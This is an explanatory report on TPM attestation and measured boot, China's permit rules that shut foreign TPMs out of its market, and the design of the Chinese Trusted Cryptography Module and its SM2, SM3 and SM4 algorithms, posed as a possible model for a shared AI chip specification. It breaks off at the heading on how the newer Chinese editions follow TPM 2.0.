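# TPM 2.0 algorithm agility, China's Trusted Cryptography Module, and what they suggest for a shared AI chip specification

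## What a Trusted Platform Module does

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component inside a computer, usually a separate chip on the motherboard but sometimes protected firmware that runs on the main processor. It holds cryptographic keys, keeps a record of the software the computer started, and signs reports of that record so another machine can check them. Most business laptops and desktops have included a TPM since the 2000s, and Microsoft requires one for Windows 11.

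The first widely used TPMs worked with two algorithms, RSA and SHA-1. China restricted foreign TPMs and built a counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), on Chinese algorithms. TPM 2.0 then made the algorithms replaceable, and in 2015 it became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889:2015, with China, Russia and the United States voting in favour. AI accelerators are the processors, such as data-centre GPUs, that developers use to train and run AI models. Rival states might one day want a common specification for features that let an outside party verify or limit how those chips are used. The question is whether the TPM specification, which split along national lines and then formally reunited, is a model for one.

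### The consortium and its chip

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), a not-for-profit industry consortium whose founders include AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, writes the TPM specifications. The group formed in spring 2003 and adopted the specifications of an earlier body, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, according to its *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007). Companies such as Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton make the chips, and PC makers such as Dell, HP and Lenovo install them. More than a billion devices now include TCG technologies, according to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026).

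Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace the TPM's hardware design to the malware of the late 1990s. Antivirus programs were the usual defence, but software cannot effectively verify itself, and malicious code that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can disable it. The computer therefore needed somewhere outside its ordinary memory to record what it had run. The TCG also wanted a part that would add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, and it settled on a passive chip that only responds to commands from the computer's software. A TPM does not scan memory, open a network connection or switch the machine off.

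### Cryptographic terms

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Changing one bit of the input gives a very different digest, and if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest.

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so both parties must hold the same secret. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

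A digital signature uses such a key pair in the other direction. The holder of the private key computes a value from a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the value was made with the private key and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. Anyone who relies on it must trust whoever signed it.

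### Measured boot

The TPM keeps its record of started software in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each just large enough for one digest. A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of them, according to Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide to checking routers and switches by engineers at Juniper Networks, Cisco and the US National Security Agency. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into a PCR. It can only send the TPM a measurement, meaning the hash of some piece of code or configuration, and ask the TPM to "extend" a register with it:

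`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The TPM appends the new measurement to the old register value, hashes the result and stores the hash in the same register.

Measured boot applies this operation at every stage of starting a computer. On a typical PC or router it runs as follows:

1. At power-on most registers hold zeros. The processor begins with a small block of firmware, the core root of trust for measurement, which hashes the main boot firmware and extends PCR 0 before that firmware runs.
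2. The firmware hashes the drivers for add-in cards into PCR 2 and the operating system's loader into PCR 4, then starts the loader.
3. The loader hashes the components of the operating system into PCR 8 and starts them.
4. The operating system may go on to measure the programs it launches, on Linux into PCR 10.

For most of these stages the neighbouring odd-numbered register covers the settings that belong to the code.

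This works because each stage measures the next one before running it. If an intruder has replaced the loader, the firmware extends PCR 4 with the false loader's digest before that loader runs, and the intruder cannot undo this. The false loader can extend the register further, but to hide itself it would have to find an input that produces the same value as a start with the genuine loader, which a sound hash function makes infeasible. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also runs the measuring code again from the beginning.

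A register that started at zero and received measurements a and then b holds H(H(0 || a) || b). The same two measurements in the opposite order give a different value. An inspector cannot identify hundreds of events from a single digest, so the computer also keeps an event log of every measurement in ordinary storage. The log needs no protection of its own against forgery, because an inspector can repeat the chain of hashes from its entries and treat any mismatch with the register as a sign of tampering.

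This procedure does not stop bad software from running. The Trusted Computing Group's philosophy, stated in its 2007 overview, is that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but may not misreport the states it has been in. By contrast, under Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, the firmware checks the loader's signature and does not start the loader if the check fails. A TPM record can still affect the machine itself through a function called sealing. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption, as Osborn and Challener describe it, ties its key to particular PCR values, so a computer with an altered loader cannot decrypt its own disk.

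Nothing measures the first block of code, because nothing runs before it. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG)'s *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the main TPM 2.0 document, calls this code and the parts of the TPM that store and report the measurements "roots of trust", and says users must trust them "because misbehavior is not detectable". Since users can't detect misbehavior themselves, the TCG relies on experts to evaluate the design. Buyers can then see from a certificate who made the part and how thorough the evaluation was.

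### The quote

In attestation, the TPM signs a report of the record, called a quote, and the machine sends it to another party. For example, a company server might check a laptop's quote before admitting the laptop to the network.

The server, called the verifier, first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Software on the laptop passes the nonce to the TPM and names the registers the verifier requested. The TPM hashes those register values, combines the result with the nonce, and signs the combination with a private key that never leaves the TPM unprotected. The laptop returns the signature with the event log and the certificates for the signing key.

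The verifier then checks that the signature matches a key certified as belonging to a genuine TPM. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent. Without this check, an intruder could record a quote while the laptop was clean and replay it later. The log must reproduce the register values. Finally, the verifier compares the digests in the log with reference values, which normally come from the software's publisher, and decides whether to accept the configuration. That decision depends on policy. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a start from a removable drive, which one administrator would regard as a security violation and another as an authorised repair.

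A forger might try to trick the TPM into signing a false report. The TPM prevents this by restricting what its signing key, called an attestation key, can sign. Every report the TPM generates about its own state begins with a fixed marker value, and the TPM will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker. Malicious software can therefore write a convincing false report but cannot get a valid signature for it.

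A quote shows the verifier only which software the machine loaded, up to the last measurement. If an intruder later exploits a flaw to take over a running program, the registers do not change. Fedorkow and colleagues explicitly leave the problem of continuously checking a running system's memory to others. They also warn that if someone steals a TPM from a genuine device and fits it into a counterfeit, the verifier may be unable to tell the two devices apart.

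### Endorsement keys and who vouches for them

A verifier who trusts a quote is trusting that a real TPM holds the signing key. Ordinary software could generate a key pair and sign invented register values, and the signature would still verify. The endorsement key, a key pair unique to one TPM, is meant to rule this out. The manufacturer normally issues a certificate for its public half that names the chip's maker, model and version. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges in the 2019 document that, without certification from a trusted party, an endorsement key is no more trustworthy than a key generated by ordinary software.

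A TPM usually signs quotes with a separate attestation key, because services that received quotes signed by the endorsement key could recognise the same machine and combine their records about its user. The owner has the TPM create the attestation key and sends the public half, along with the endorsement certificate, to a certification authority. The authority encrypts a challenge to the endorsement key. Only the TPM that holds the private half of the endorsement key can decrypt the challenge, and it releases the answer only if it also holds the attestation key. Once the authority receives the correct answer, it issues a certificate for the attestation key that leaves out the machine's identity. Privacy matters less for network equipment, so its makers can skip this exchange and ship each device with an attestation key and a certificate that carries the device's serial number.

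A verifier who accepts a quote therefore relies on several companies. The chip maker vouches for the endorsement key. The computer maker may add a platform certificate, which confirms that this TPM belongs to this machine. The certification authority vouches for the attestation key, and the software publisher vouches for the reference values. The TPM 2.0 document allows other arrangements, and owners can install their own keys and certificates, but the chain of trust usually begins in the chip maker's factory.

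### TPM 1.2

TPM 1.2 was the version that spread these functions through the PC market. It also became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889:2009, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* page. It supported RSA for public-key encryption and signatures and SHA-1 for hashing, and its data structures were designed around both algorithms.

That choice was partly due to US export law. Osborn and Challener write that a symmetric cipher would have made TPM 1.2 much simpler, but that US law at the time imposed record-keeping duties on exporters of chips that contained one, and computer makers could not realistically have met them. The TCG therefore used RSA for everything, including jobs for which it is slow and awkward. For example, a TPM has little memory, so it permanently keeps only one storage key and returns other keys to the computer in encrypted form. TPM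 1.2 had to encrypt each of those keys with RSA.

SHA-1's designers intended that finding two inputs with the same digest would take about 2^80 attempts. An attack in 2005 reduced that number to 2^69, and by 2013 estimates were near 2^61.5. This weakness threatens measured boot because an attacker who can create a harmful file with the same digest as a harmless one can swap the two without changing any register. The TCG could not simply replace SHA-1 in version 1.2 because a longer digest would not fit the existing key structure.

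### Why governments care

In August 2013, some weeks into the disclosures about US surveillance, Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, wrote that combining Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 meant "a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware used" for users (translated in Redmond Magazine, 2013). The statement was more limited than some headlines implied. In the German text, which Matthias Kirschner posted to a Free Software Foundation Europe mailing list and Volker (2013) quoted in a reply, the BSI expressly said that it was not warning the public, companies or the federal administration against Windows 8, and referred only to critical aspects in certain uses. NDTV noted that the BSI did not specify how the loss of control would occur.

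The cryptographer Rüdiger Weis raised a more specific worry in an interview with the newspaper Die Zeit, according to a second-hand account in Wolf Street's *LEAKED*. If a manufacturer generates a chip's secret key outside the chip and then transfers it in, Weis argued, someone can copy the key on the way. He named no factory where this had happened, but the design creates the opportunity, because the Trusted Computing Group's 2007 overview expects the TPM vendor to generate the endorsement key during manufacture. A buyer who distrusts the factory can have a new key created after delivery, but the overview cautions that this key may carry a weaker endorsement.

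An intruder with a copy of the endorsement key could answer the certification authority's challenge, obtain a certificate for an attestation key held outside any TPM, and sign whatever register values the verifier expects. The copy alone would not open an encrypted disk, because the TPM creates its storage keys separately. But the manufacturer also designed the random number generator and firmware that create those storage keys, and a buyer has no practical way to inspect either from outside. The choice of algorithm creates a similar risk, because anyone who knew of an unpublished weakness in the signature scheme could forge quotes from every TPM that used it, without access to a factory. A government that puts TPMs in its ministries and power stations therefore has to trust the chips' manufacturer, and whoever chose the algorithms, with the keys of every machine that carries one.

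## How China restricted foreign TPMs before 2015

China's government responded to this problem of trust by using permits to control which firms could make and sell cryptographic products in the country. The permits began in 1999, more than three years before the Trusted Computing Group formed, and later came to cover TPMs through the regulator's use of the term "core function".

### The 1999 regulations

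The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its regulations on commercial cryptography as Order 273. According to Koops (2013), in *People's Republic of China*, the regulations took effect on 7 October 1999 and were published about a week later, on 15 October.

"Commercial" cryptography here means cryptography that protects any information that is not a state secret. The rules cover both a bank's network and a tourist's encrypted laptop. *Casting a wide net* (Cloutier and Cohen, 2011), a guide for exporters by two trade lawyers, quotes Article 2 as covering products for "encrypting protection or security authentication of information". The reference to authentication matters for the TPM because measured boot and attestation let one machine prove something to another, rather than keep information secret.

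Order 273 required a permit for almost every step in a product's life. Only firms authorised by the regulator could sell cryptographic products, and they could sell only products it had approved. The same control covered development, production, repair, import and export. Foreign organisations and individuals, including short-term visitors, needed a licence before using any encryption product in China, and only diplomatic missions were exempt. Offenders risked fines, seizure of equipment and prosecution. According to Laskai and Segal's *The Encryption Debate in China* (2019), the regulator could also inspect a company's systems and source code. The regulator was then the State Encryption Management Commission and later became the State Cryptography Administration, which foreign companies often call OSCCA after its commercial office.

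### The "core function" clarification

In late January 2000, Chinese authorities told all business and private users to register products with encryption, according to Linux Today's *China eases crypto restrictions*, a digest of a press report. Foreign companies objected strongly. Microsoft and others feared the rules would expose their trade secrets and push them out of the Chinese market.

The commission backed down on 13 March 2000 with a clarification that limited the regulations to specialised hardware and software "for which encryption and decoding operations are core functions". The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) quotes it in comments on that year's draft revision of Order 273. The clarification expressly excluded mobile phones, Windows and web browsers. Laskai and Segal say laptops were exempt too, since encryption is only a secondary function of a laptop.

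The exemption had a weak legal basis. Cloutier and Cohen point out that it came from a body below the State Council, so it described how officials meant to enforce Order 273 but did not amend the order. Even so, the regulator confirmed ten years later that its practice on core functions would not change, according to the European Chamber's *Meeting with Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA) Regarding Bulletin 18* (2010).

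### TPMs as core encryption products

This test is hard to apply to a TPM inside a laptop. The TPM is a component of a machine that people buy for other reasons, but considered as a separate product, it does little except hold keys, compute hashes and sign data.

Laskai and Segal report that the regulator fined Hewlett-Packard in 2005 for selling laptops with an unapproved security chip. They do not identify the chip as a TPM, but the fine shows that the regulator had come to require approval for a security chip even when the computer containing it was exempt.

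On 11 December 2005 the regulator issued detailed rules on the research, production and sale of cryptographic products. Only firms it authorised could manufacture them, and it had to approve each type of product. Sellers needed a separate licence. Two sets of rules dated 24 March 2007 covered use. Chinese citizens and companies could use approved, Chinese-made products without a licence. Foreign-invested enterprises, meaning companies incorporated in China with foreign owners, could apply to use foreign products if they demonstrated a need. Foreign organisations and visitors had to apply for a licence to use almost any encryption product.

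In 2007, the regulator began to treat TPMs and smart cards as core encryption products, according to the database of trade restrictions kept by ECIPE, a European trade-policy think tank. Existing rules required permits to produce or sell core products, and ECIPE reports that in practice only Chinese or Chinese-owned companies could get them. Foreign and foreign-invested companies, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign chip makers, could therefore no longer produce or sell TPMs or smart cards.

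ECIPE cites no published order for the change, so 2007 is best treated as the approximate date of a shift in administrative practice. The fine on Hewlett-Packard suggests the shift had started earlier. The evidence for the classification itself is better, because people who worked with the approval scheme still described TPMs this way in 2015.

### The certified product list

China's cryptography regulator published a list of approved products, which had 1,322 entries by October 2015. Products with cryptography as their core function had to be on the list before anyone could sell or use them in China. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015), a conference presentation by two staff members of atsec China, an independent testing laboratory, names the TPM chip as an example of such a product, along with smart card chips and USB tokens.

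To submit its own product for approval, a company first had to show that it could design the product and had a factory to make it, which the regulator rechecked every three years. The company then submitted its design documents, and the regulator replied with comments within 21 days. After any corrections, a panel of eight to ten experts, at least half of them from outside the regulator, examined the product on site. The process took around six months. No independent laboratory took part, and Li and Liu complain that applicants could learn little about the requirements before applying.

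Products other than chips had to contain a certified chip, and a general-purpose chip that ran the algorithms in software did not qualify. Yet Li and Liu also say that the sales restriction did not affect software or firmware products. This seems to exempt a TPM that runs as firmware on a computer's main processor, though they do not discuss that case.

### Rules for government buyers

Public bodies faced tighter limits. In December 2007 China's Ministry of Finance (2007) ordered state organs, public institutions and other bodies that spent public money to buy domestic products, and to seek approval for any import they needed. It defined imports as goods made outside China's customs territory, so a foreign-brand computer assembled in China did not count.

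From 1 March 2008, Chinese government buyers had to choose information technology containing cryptography from an official catalogue if it was for national security uses. Nine ministries and agencies jointly imposed this restriction, and the Ministry of Finance and the cryptography regulator maintained the catalogue, U.S. Embassy Beijing (2008) reported in a diplomatic cable. The restriction applied even if cryptography was not the product's core function. It did not cover private buyers or, by the embassy's description, government purchases for other uses.

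Many private buyers were covered by separate rules, the Multi-Level Protection Scheme of 2007. The Ministry of Public Security graded computer systems from one to five by the harm their failure could do to national security and public order. At level three and above, which could include banks, hospitals and universities, operators had to use domestic technology in their core systems and Chinese encryption algorithms. An American industry association estimated that the scheme covered $35 billion to $40 billion of the nearly $60 billion that China's companies and public sector spent on information technology in 2010. Laskai and Segal, however, describe enforcement as uneven.

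### How far this was a ban

Osborn and Challener wrote in 2013 that "Western encryption algorithms are illegal in China" and that commercial products must use Chinese ones. Li and Liu describe an approval scheme with "no limitation on standard algorithm", but they state on the same slide that nobody may lawfully sell or use foreign encryption products in China. Much of the confusion comes from treating restrictions on algorithms, chip sales and chip use as one matter.

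The rules that Cloutier and Cohen summarise regulate products and companies, and contain no list of forbidden algorithms. In May 2008 Qiang Zhijun, a director at the cryptography regulator, told American trade officials that products did not have to use Chinese algorithms and that publicly available foreign ones could also pass its tests, provided the regulator could review the source code. But she was speaking of secure databases, operating systems, routers and smart card operating systems, so her answer does not establish whether the same was true of TPMs. According to ECIPE, China's assurance to its trading partners in 2000 had limited "Chinese-only" encryption requirements to products whose core function is encryption, a category that later included TPMs.

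Li and Liu's slides offer a way to reconcile these statements. They list the use of Chinese commercial algorithms among the conditions for certification, but Li and Liu also ask whether China might later drop the standard algorithms. That question makes sense only if certified products could still contain both. A security chip therefore most likely needed the Chinese algorithms to gain approval but could also include RSA or SHA. Osborn and Challener are right about the mandate for security chips, but wrong, or at least too sweeping, about illegality.

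Sellers of TPMs in China needed approval, and foreign makers could not get it, so it is fair to say foreign TPMs were banned, even though the written rules set up a licensing system.

Official Chinese records show that the government licensed the use of foreign cryptography rather than banning it altogether. Fu, Zhou and Tan, three Chinese lawyers, list the approvals that the State Council abolished in September 2017. One had allowed foreign-invested enterprises to use foreign cryptographic products, and another had allowed foreign organisations and individuals to use cryptographic products in China. On 1 December, China's State Cryptography Administration (2017) repealed the matching 2007 rules.

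The import rules followed the same pattern. The import catalogue of December 2009 listed nine kinds of product, mostly encrypting fax machines, telephones and routers, but not TPMs. Importers also needed a licence for unlisted goods if they knew or should have known that the goods contained encryption technology. By the end of 2012, licences were routine enough for China's General Administration of Customs (2012) to announce an electronic system for checking them, with trials in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Shenzhen.

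### What PC makers did

By September 2006, Lenovo was selling PCs with the Hengzhi chip, a Chinese-designed part with functions similar to a TPM's. The chip did not follow the Trusted Computing Group's specifications, and its own specifications were not public, so outsiders could not compare it with a TPM in detail. This was before the regulator reportedly changed its practice in 2007, and before China issued specifications for the Trusted Cryptography Module that December.

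Foreign PC makers could also adapt. Osborn and Challener report that Dell and Lenovo both fitted the Chinese module in their TPM-equipped models sold in China. Dell had to buy one inexpensive part from another supplier and keep a separate version of its computers for China. European and American TPM makers could not adapt this way, because the part being replaced was their whole product. The European Chamber's working group for smart card and semiconductor companies still complained in its *Information Security Position Paper 2015/2016* (2015) that China, unlike most countries, regulated commercial encryption and state security encryption as one subject.

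### China's reasons and the foreign objections

Chinese officials had followed American encryption policy closely. U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China* (1999) records that in June 1999, four months before Order 273, staff of China's national certification centre for information security asked American diplomats about a proposed US key recovery system, in which someone other than the user keeps a means of decrypting the user's data. A foreign government had an obvious reason to be careful about buying American products that might one day include key recovery. Laskai and Segal criticize much of China's policy but accept that its leaders had real concerns about depending on foreign suppliers. They write that Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 confirmed what many in China already believed.

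China's open dispute with the United States was mainly about related rules for other security products. In August 2007 China notified the World Trade Organization of 13 draft regulations that would require commercial security products, from firewalls to smart card operating systems, to be tested and certified. These rules did not cover TPMs, but the American embassy saw the drafts and the new Trusted Cryptography Module as part of one effort to promote domestic standards and reduce reliance on foreign technology. The certification rules were due to take effect on 1 May 2009, according to China Law & Practice's *Computer security rules stir debate* (2008).

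In May 2008, Timothy Wineland, a deputy assistant US Trade Representative, told China's certification authority in Beijing that no other country required such testing for ordinary commercial products. He asked whether companies would have to hand over source code, and said most countries required it only in limited amounts and at the levels of assurance typical of national security systems. He also noted that testing commonly took 4 to 24 months. American trade associations added that every Chinese testing laboratory had ties to the government and that foreign companies had had no part in writing the standards. They warned that manufacturers might have to keep "bifurcated product lines", one for China and one for everywhere else, which is what happened with TPMs.

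Liu Weijun, the authority's chief technical supervisor, replied that information security served China's economic, social and political interests and that the rules complied with China's trade obligations. Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, gave him a reasonable precedent on source code, since it also requires a source code review above a certain level of assurance. Neither man disputed that a state may inspect products it buys to protect its own secrets, but they disagreed about how far such inspection should extend into the ordinary market.

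After protests from foreign industry groups, Chinese officials narrowed the certification rules to certain government purchases, according to an April 2010 press report preserved in Infowarrior's *China to Enforce New Encryption Rules*. The officials denied that their policies discriminated and complained of protectionism in the United States and elsewhere. This did not help foreign TPM makers, who still faced a separate permit requirement for core encryption products.

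Critics thought the security argument was a pretext for industrial policy. Order 273 focused on the commercial sector rather than government ministries, and Shazeda Ahmed and Steven Weber, whom Laskai and Segal cite, infer from this that economic aims came first. That inference is shaky, since the military and the Communist Party already had separate encryption systems and suppliers. The Ministry of Finance's purchasing rules are better evidence. Their stated purpose is to promote Chinese innovation, and under them buyers should prefer foreign suppliers who transfer technology.

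For TPMs, both motives led to the same rule, that the manufacturer be domestic. A source code review can expose a flaw in a chip's firmware, but it cannot show whether someone at the factory kept a copy of the endorsement key, so a government worried about that has a security reason to require a domestic manufacturer. The rule also gives domestic manufacturers the market. Foreign companies in China then faced a version of Germany's problem, because their computers depended on chips from makers that the Chinese state had selected. The 2005 production rules also required manufacturers that supplied the government to submit encryption keys to the regulator.

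## How the Trusted Cryptography Module works

The Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) does the same basic work as a TPM and, like a TPM, only responds to commands. The first TCMs differed from TPM 1.2 in their algorithms, certificates and some of their commands. Since 2020, the Chinese standards have followed the TPM 2.0 command set but still specify only Chinese algorithms.

### The standards

China's State Cryptography Administration issued the main TCM standards on 22 November 2012. GM/T 0011 covers the "cryptographic support platform", which is the module and its supporting software. GM/T 0012 covers the module's commands, and GM/T 0013 covers tests of whether a product implements them correctly. GB/T 29829, a national standard with the same title as GM/T 0011, followed in 2013.

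New editions of three of these standards are now in force. The regulator replaced GM/T 0012 in December 2020 and GM/T 0011 in December 2023, and the national standards body replaced GB/T 29829 in April 2022. English translations use several names for the regulator, including State Cryptography Management and National Cryptography Administration.

Chinese companies and institutes wrote the texts. Legend Holdings (Lenovo's parent company), the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the army's National University of Defense Technology helped draft *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020).

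### The module and its roots of trust

The 2012 edition of GM/T 0011 defines the TCM as a hardware module with protected memory, according to Code of China's *Trusted computing--Functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2012). Like a TPM, the platform has three roots of trust. In 2012 the regulator defined them as follows:

- The root of trust for measurement is the unit that takes the first measurement.
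- The root of trust for storage is the storage master key, which protects the module's other keys.
- The root of trust for reporting is the endorsement key.

The current edition, the State Cryptographic Administration's *Trusted computing* (2023), treats storage and reporting as functions of the module rather than as particular keys. The module's protected memory holds the measurements, and its reporting function signs selected contents of that memory. The Trusted Computing Group describes the roots of trust in TPM 2.0 in the same way.

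A computer with a TCM measures its software stage by stage, like one with a TPM, and the TCM extends its PCRs with the same formula. The manufacturer guarantees that the first code to run is correct.

In the Chinese text, the measuring code at each stage also checks whether the next component is intact before running it. If the component has been altered, the computer reports the problem and follows a set policy, whereas a TPM's measured boot would only record the change. The event log must also hold more detail. *Trusted computing* (National Cryptography Administration, 2020), the translated text of GM/T 0012-2020, requires each entry to give at least the measuring component, the thing it measured, the register's value before and after, and the time.

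Only work that needs protection runs inside the module. The rest runs on the main processor, in software called the TCM service module. The regulator's standard *GM/T 0058-2018* divides this software into three layers. Applications call the application service at the top. The core service in the middle manages the module, its keys and the event records, and a device driver library at the bottom passes commands to the chip. The Trusted Computing Group's software for TPM 1.2 has the same three layers under nearly the same names.

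### Two certificates instead of one

As with a TPM, the manufacturer generates the TCM's endorsement key and a trusted party certifies it.

A TCM creates a platform identity key inside the chip and signs quotes with it, as a TPM does with its attestation key. The first-generation TCM could hold a second certified key pair, the platform encryption key, which other parties could use to encrypt data for that computer. *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, a Chinese policy paper from 2016, counts this "double-certificate structure" among China's own innovations.

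The identity key must come from inside the module, but GM/T 0011-2012 includes functions for requesting a platform encryption key, getting its certificate and importing the key. In the Chinese certificate system, a key management centre commonly generates encryption keys and keeps copies so that data can be recovered later. A centre that did this for a TCM could read data encrypted to the platform encryption key, but could not forge the computer's quotes. This is a form of key recovery, which Chinese officials had questioned American diplomats about in 1999.

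### Comparison with TPM 1.2

The table compares the first-generation TCM with TPM 1.2. The TPM commands come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 4* (2009), and its hash and register sizes come from *Trust-in-the-Middle* (2015). The TCM column follows the 23 command groups in the testing standard GM/T 0013, State Cryptography Management's *Trusted computing* (2012).

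| Function | TPM 1.2 | First-generation TCM |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key algorithm | RSA | SM2 |
| Hash and PCR size | SHA-1, 160 bits | SM3, 256 bits |
| Extend a PCR and sign a quote | TPM_Extend, TPM_Quote | TCM_Extend, TCM_Quote |
| Create an identity key | TPM_MakeIdentity | TCM_MakeIdentity |
| Certified encryption key | No equivalent | TCM_ActivatePEK |
| Seal data to PCR values | TPM_Seal, TPM_Unseal | TCM_Seal, TCM_Unseal |
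| Decrypt with a private key | TPM_UnBind | TCM_SM2Decrypt |
| Symmetric encryption of a user's data | No command | TCM_SM4Encrypt, TCM_SM4Decrypt |
| Agree a shared key with another party | No command | Key agreement commands |
| Prove the right to use a key | Three protocols: OIAP, OSAP, DSAP | One protocol, opened with TCM_APCreate |
| Delegate the owner's rights | Seven commands | No command group |
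| Anonymous attestation | TPM_DAA_Join, TPM_DAA_Sign | No command group |

Many TCM commands are TPM 1.2 commands with a new prefix, so the Chinese designers clearly worked from the TPM's design. They also simplified it. To use a protected key, a program must first open a session in which it proves that it has the key's password. TPM 1.2 has separate protocols for sessions that can use any object, sessions tied to a single object, and delegated rights, while the TCM uses one protocol for all sessions.

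The TCM's designers did not face the US export rules that had kept a symmetric cipher out of TPM 1.2, and their chip could encrypt a user's data directly with SM4.

The TCM's largest omission is anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is, even to the authority that issued its credentials. A TCM owner has to rely on the certification authority to keep the machine's identity private.

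The tests in GM/T 0013 check only whether commands behave as specified, so a product needs a separate security evaluation. A manufacturer may build a test mode with a fixed endorsement key so that every run gives predictable results. State Cryptography Management prohibits manufacturers from putting modules that offer only this mode in finished products. If such a module reached customers, anyone who knew the fixed key could impersonate it.

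### SM3 and SM4

SM3 is a hash function with a 256-bit output, the same length as SHA-256's. It processes a message in 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a running value in 64 steps. A generic search for two inputs with the same output takes about 2^128 attempts, so the first-generation TCM had a much stronger hash than the TPM 1.2 chips it replaced.

SM4 is a symmetric cipher with a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key. It splits each block into four 32-bit words, X0 to X3, and produces a new word in each of 32 rounds:

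`X[i+4] = X[i] XOR T(X[i+1] XOR X[i+2] XOR X[i+3] XOR rk[i])`

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Each rk[i] is a round key derived from the main key, and T is a fixed function that replaces each byte using a lookup table and then mixes the resulting bits. The last four words, in reverse order, are the encrypted block. To decrypt, a chip runs the same rounds with the round keys in reverse order, so one circuit can both encrypt and decrypt.

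### SM2 signatures

SM2 is a set of public-key methods for signatures, encryption and key exchange. China's regulator announced it in December 2010, according to O'Reilly's *SM2 Public-Key Encryption Algorithm*, three years after the first TCM specification.

The module's signature scheme uses an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b when all arithmetic is modulo a prime p. A rule for adding points lets us multiply a point by a whole number through repeated addition. All users share a base point G, and adding n copies of G gives the curve's zero element. The signer picks a secret number d and publishes the point P = dG. Computing P from d is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from P on a conventional computer when the numbers are large enough.

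ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature algorithm in the US standards, uses the same quantities in different equations. In both, M is the message, e is its digest as a number, and k is a random number that the signer uses once and keeps secret.

| Step | SM2 | ECDSA |
|---|---|---|
| Compute e | Hash of Z followed by M | Hash of M |
| Compute a random point | (x₁, y₁) = kG | (x₁, y₁) = kG |
| First half of the signature | r = (e + x₁) mod n | r = x₁ mod n |
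| Second half of the signature | s = (1 + d)⁻¹(k − rd) mod n | s = k⁻¹(e + rd) mod n |
| Verifier's multipliers | s and t = (r + s) mod n | u = es⁻¹ mod n and v = rs⁻¹ mod n |
| Verifier's point (x, y) | sG + tP | uG + vP |
| Accept if | (e + x) mod n = r | x mod n = r |

The verifier of an SM2 signature can recover the signer's random point, kG, because P = dG makes sG + tP = (s + (r + s)d)G = (s(1 + d) + rd)G = kG. The signer starts again with a new k if r or s is zero, or if r + k = n. In the last case, t would be zero and the public key would have no effect on the check.

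Here is one signature on a toy curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1) and n = 19. The private key is d = 7, which gives P = 7G = (0, 6). Suppose the digest is e = 6.

1. The signer picks k = 5 and computes 5G = (9, 16), so x₁ = 9.
2. The first half is r = 6 + 9 = 15.
3. The inverse of 1 + d = 8 is 12, because 8 × 12 = 96, which leaves 1 when divided by 19. The second half is s = 12 × (5 − 15 × 7) mod 19 = 16.
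4. The verifier receives (15, 16) and computes t = 15 + 16 = 31, which is 12 modulo 19.
5. The verifier computes 16G = (10, 11) and 12P = (13, 7). Their sum is (9, 16), the signer's random point.
6. The check gives 6 + 9 = 15, which equals r, and the verifier accepts.

If someone alters the message so that its digest becomes 7, the check gives 16 and the verifier rejects it. With the same numbers, an ECDSA signer would produce r = 9 and s = 10.

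The signer must keep k as secret as d, because anyone who learns k for one SM2 signature can compute d = (k − s)/(r + s) mod n, which gives 7 in this example. ECDSA has the same weakness. The TCM standards refer to a national test for randomness, but a generator can pass statistical tests and still be predictable to its designer.

### The identity hash

Z is a hash of the signer's identity and public key together with the curve:

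`Z = SM3(length of ID || ID || a || b || G || P)`

`e = SM3(Z || M)`

Including the public key in Z ties the signature to that key. In the toy example, where e is set to 6, the signature (15, 16) also verifies under the public key (10, 6), which the signer never used. In real SM2, a different public key changes Z and therefore e, so the signature no longer verifies.

The signer and verifier of an SM2 signature must use the same identity string, or a genuine signature will fail verification. Yang (2021) explains in *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* that the Chinese rules set the string for checking a certificate to "1234567812345678", but certificate authorities may choose others. Yang's specification, which covers secure internet connections, uses a different string for the rest of the exchange. A standard that admits SM2 therefore has to specify the identity string as well as the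 algorithm.

SM2 also has one fixed 256-bit curve, while ECDSA works with many. Yang lists the curve's constant b without a derivation. A foreign user can't rule out, from the number alone, that the designers picked a curve with a hidden weakness. Critics have made a similar complaint about the US government's curves, whose published seeds have no explanation.

### Public cryptanalysis

In March 2021 Yang, an engineer at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, wrote that there were no known weak keys for SM2, SM3 or SM4 and that nobody had found security issues in them. He said this briefly while describing how to use the algorithms and did not survey attacks, but it fits the research published by then, in which attacks on SM3 and SM4 worked only on versions with fewer rounds than the standards require. SM2's security depends on the same mathematical problem as ECDSA's, and a large quantum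 computer would break both.

### How the new editions follow TPM 2.0

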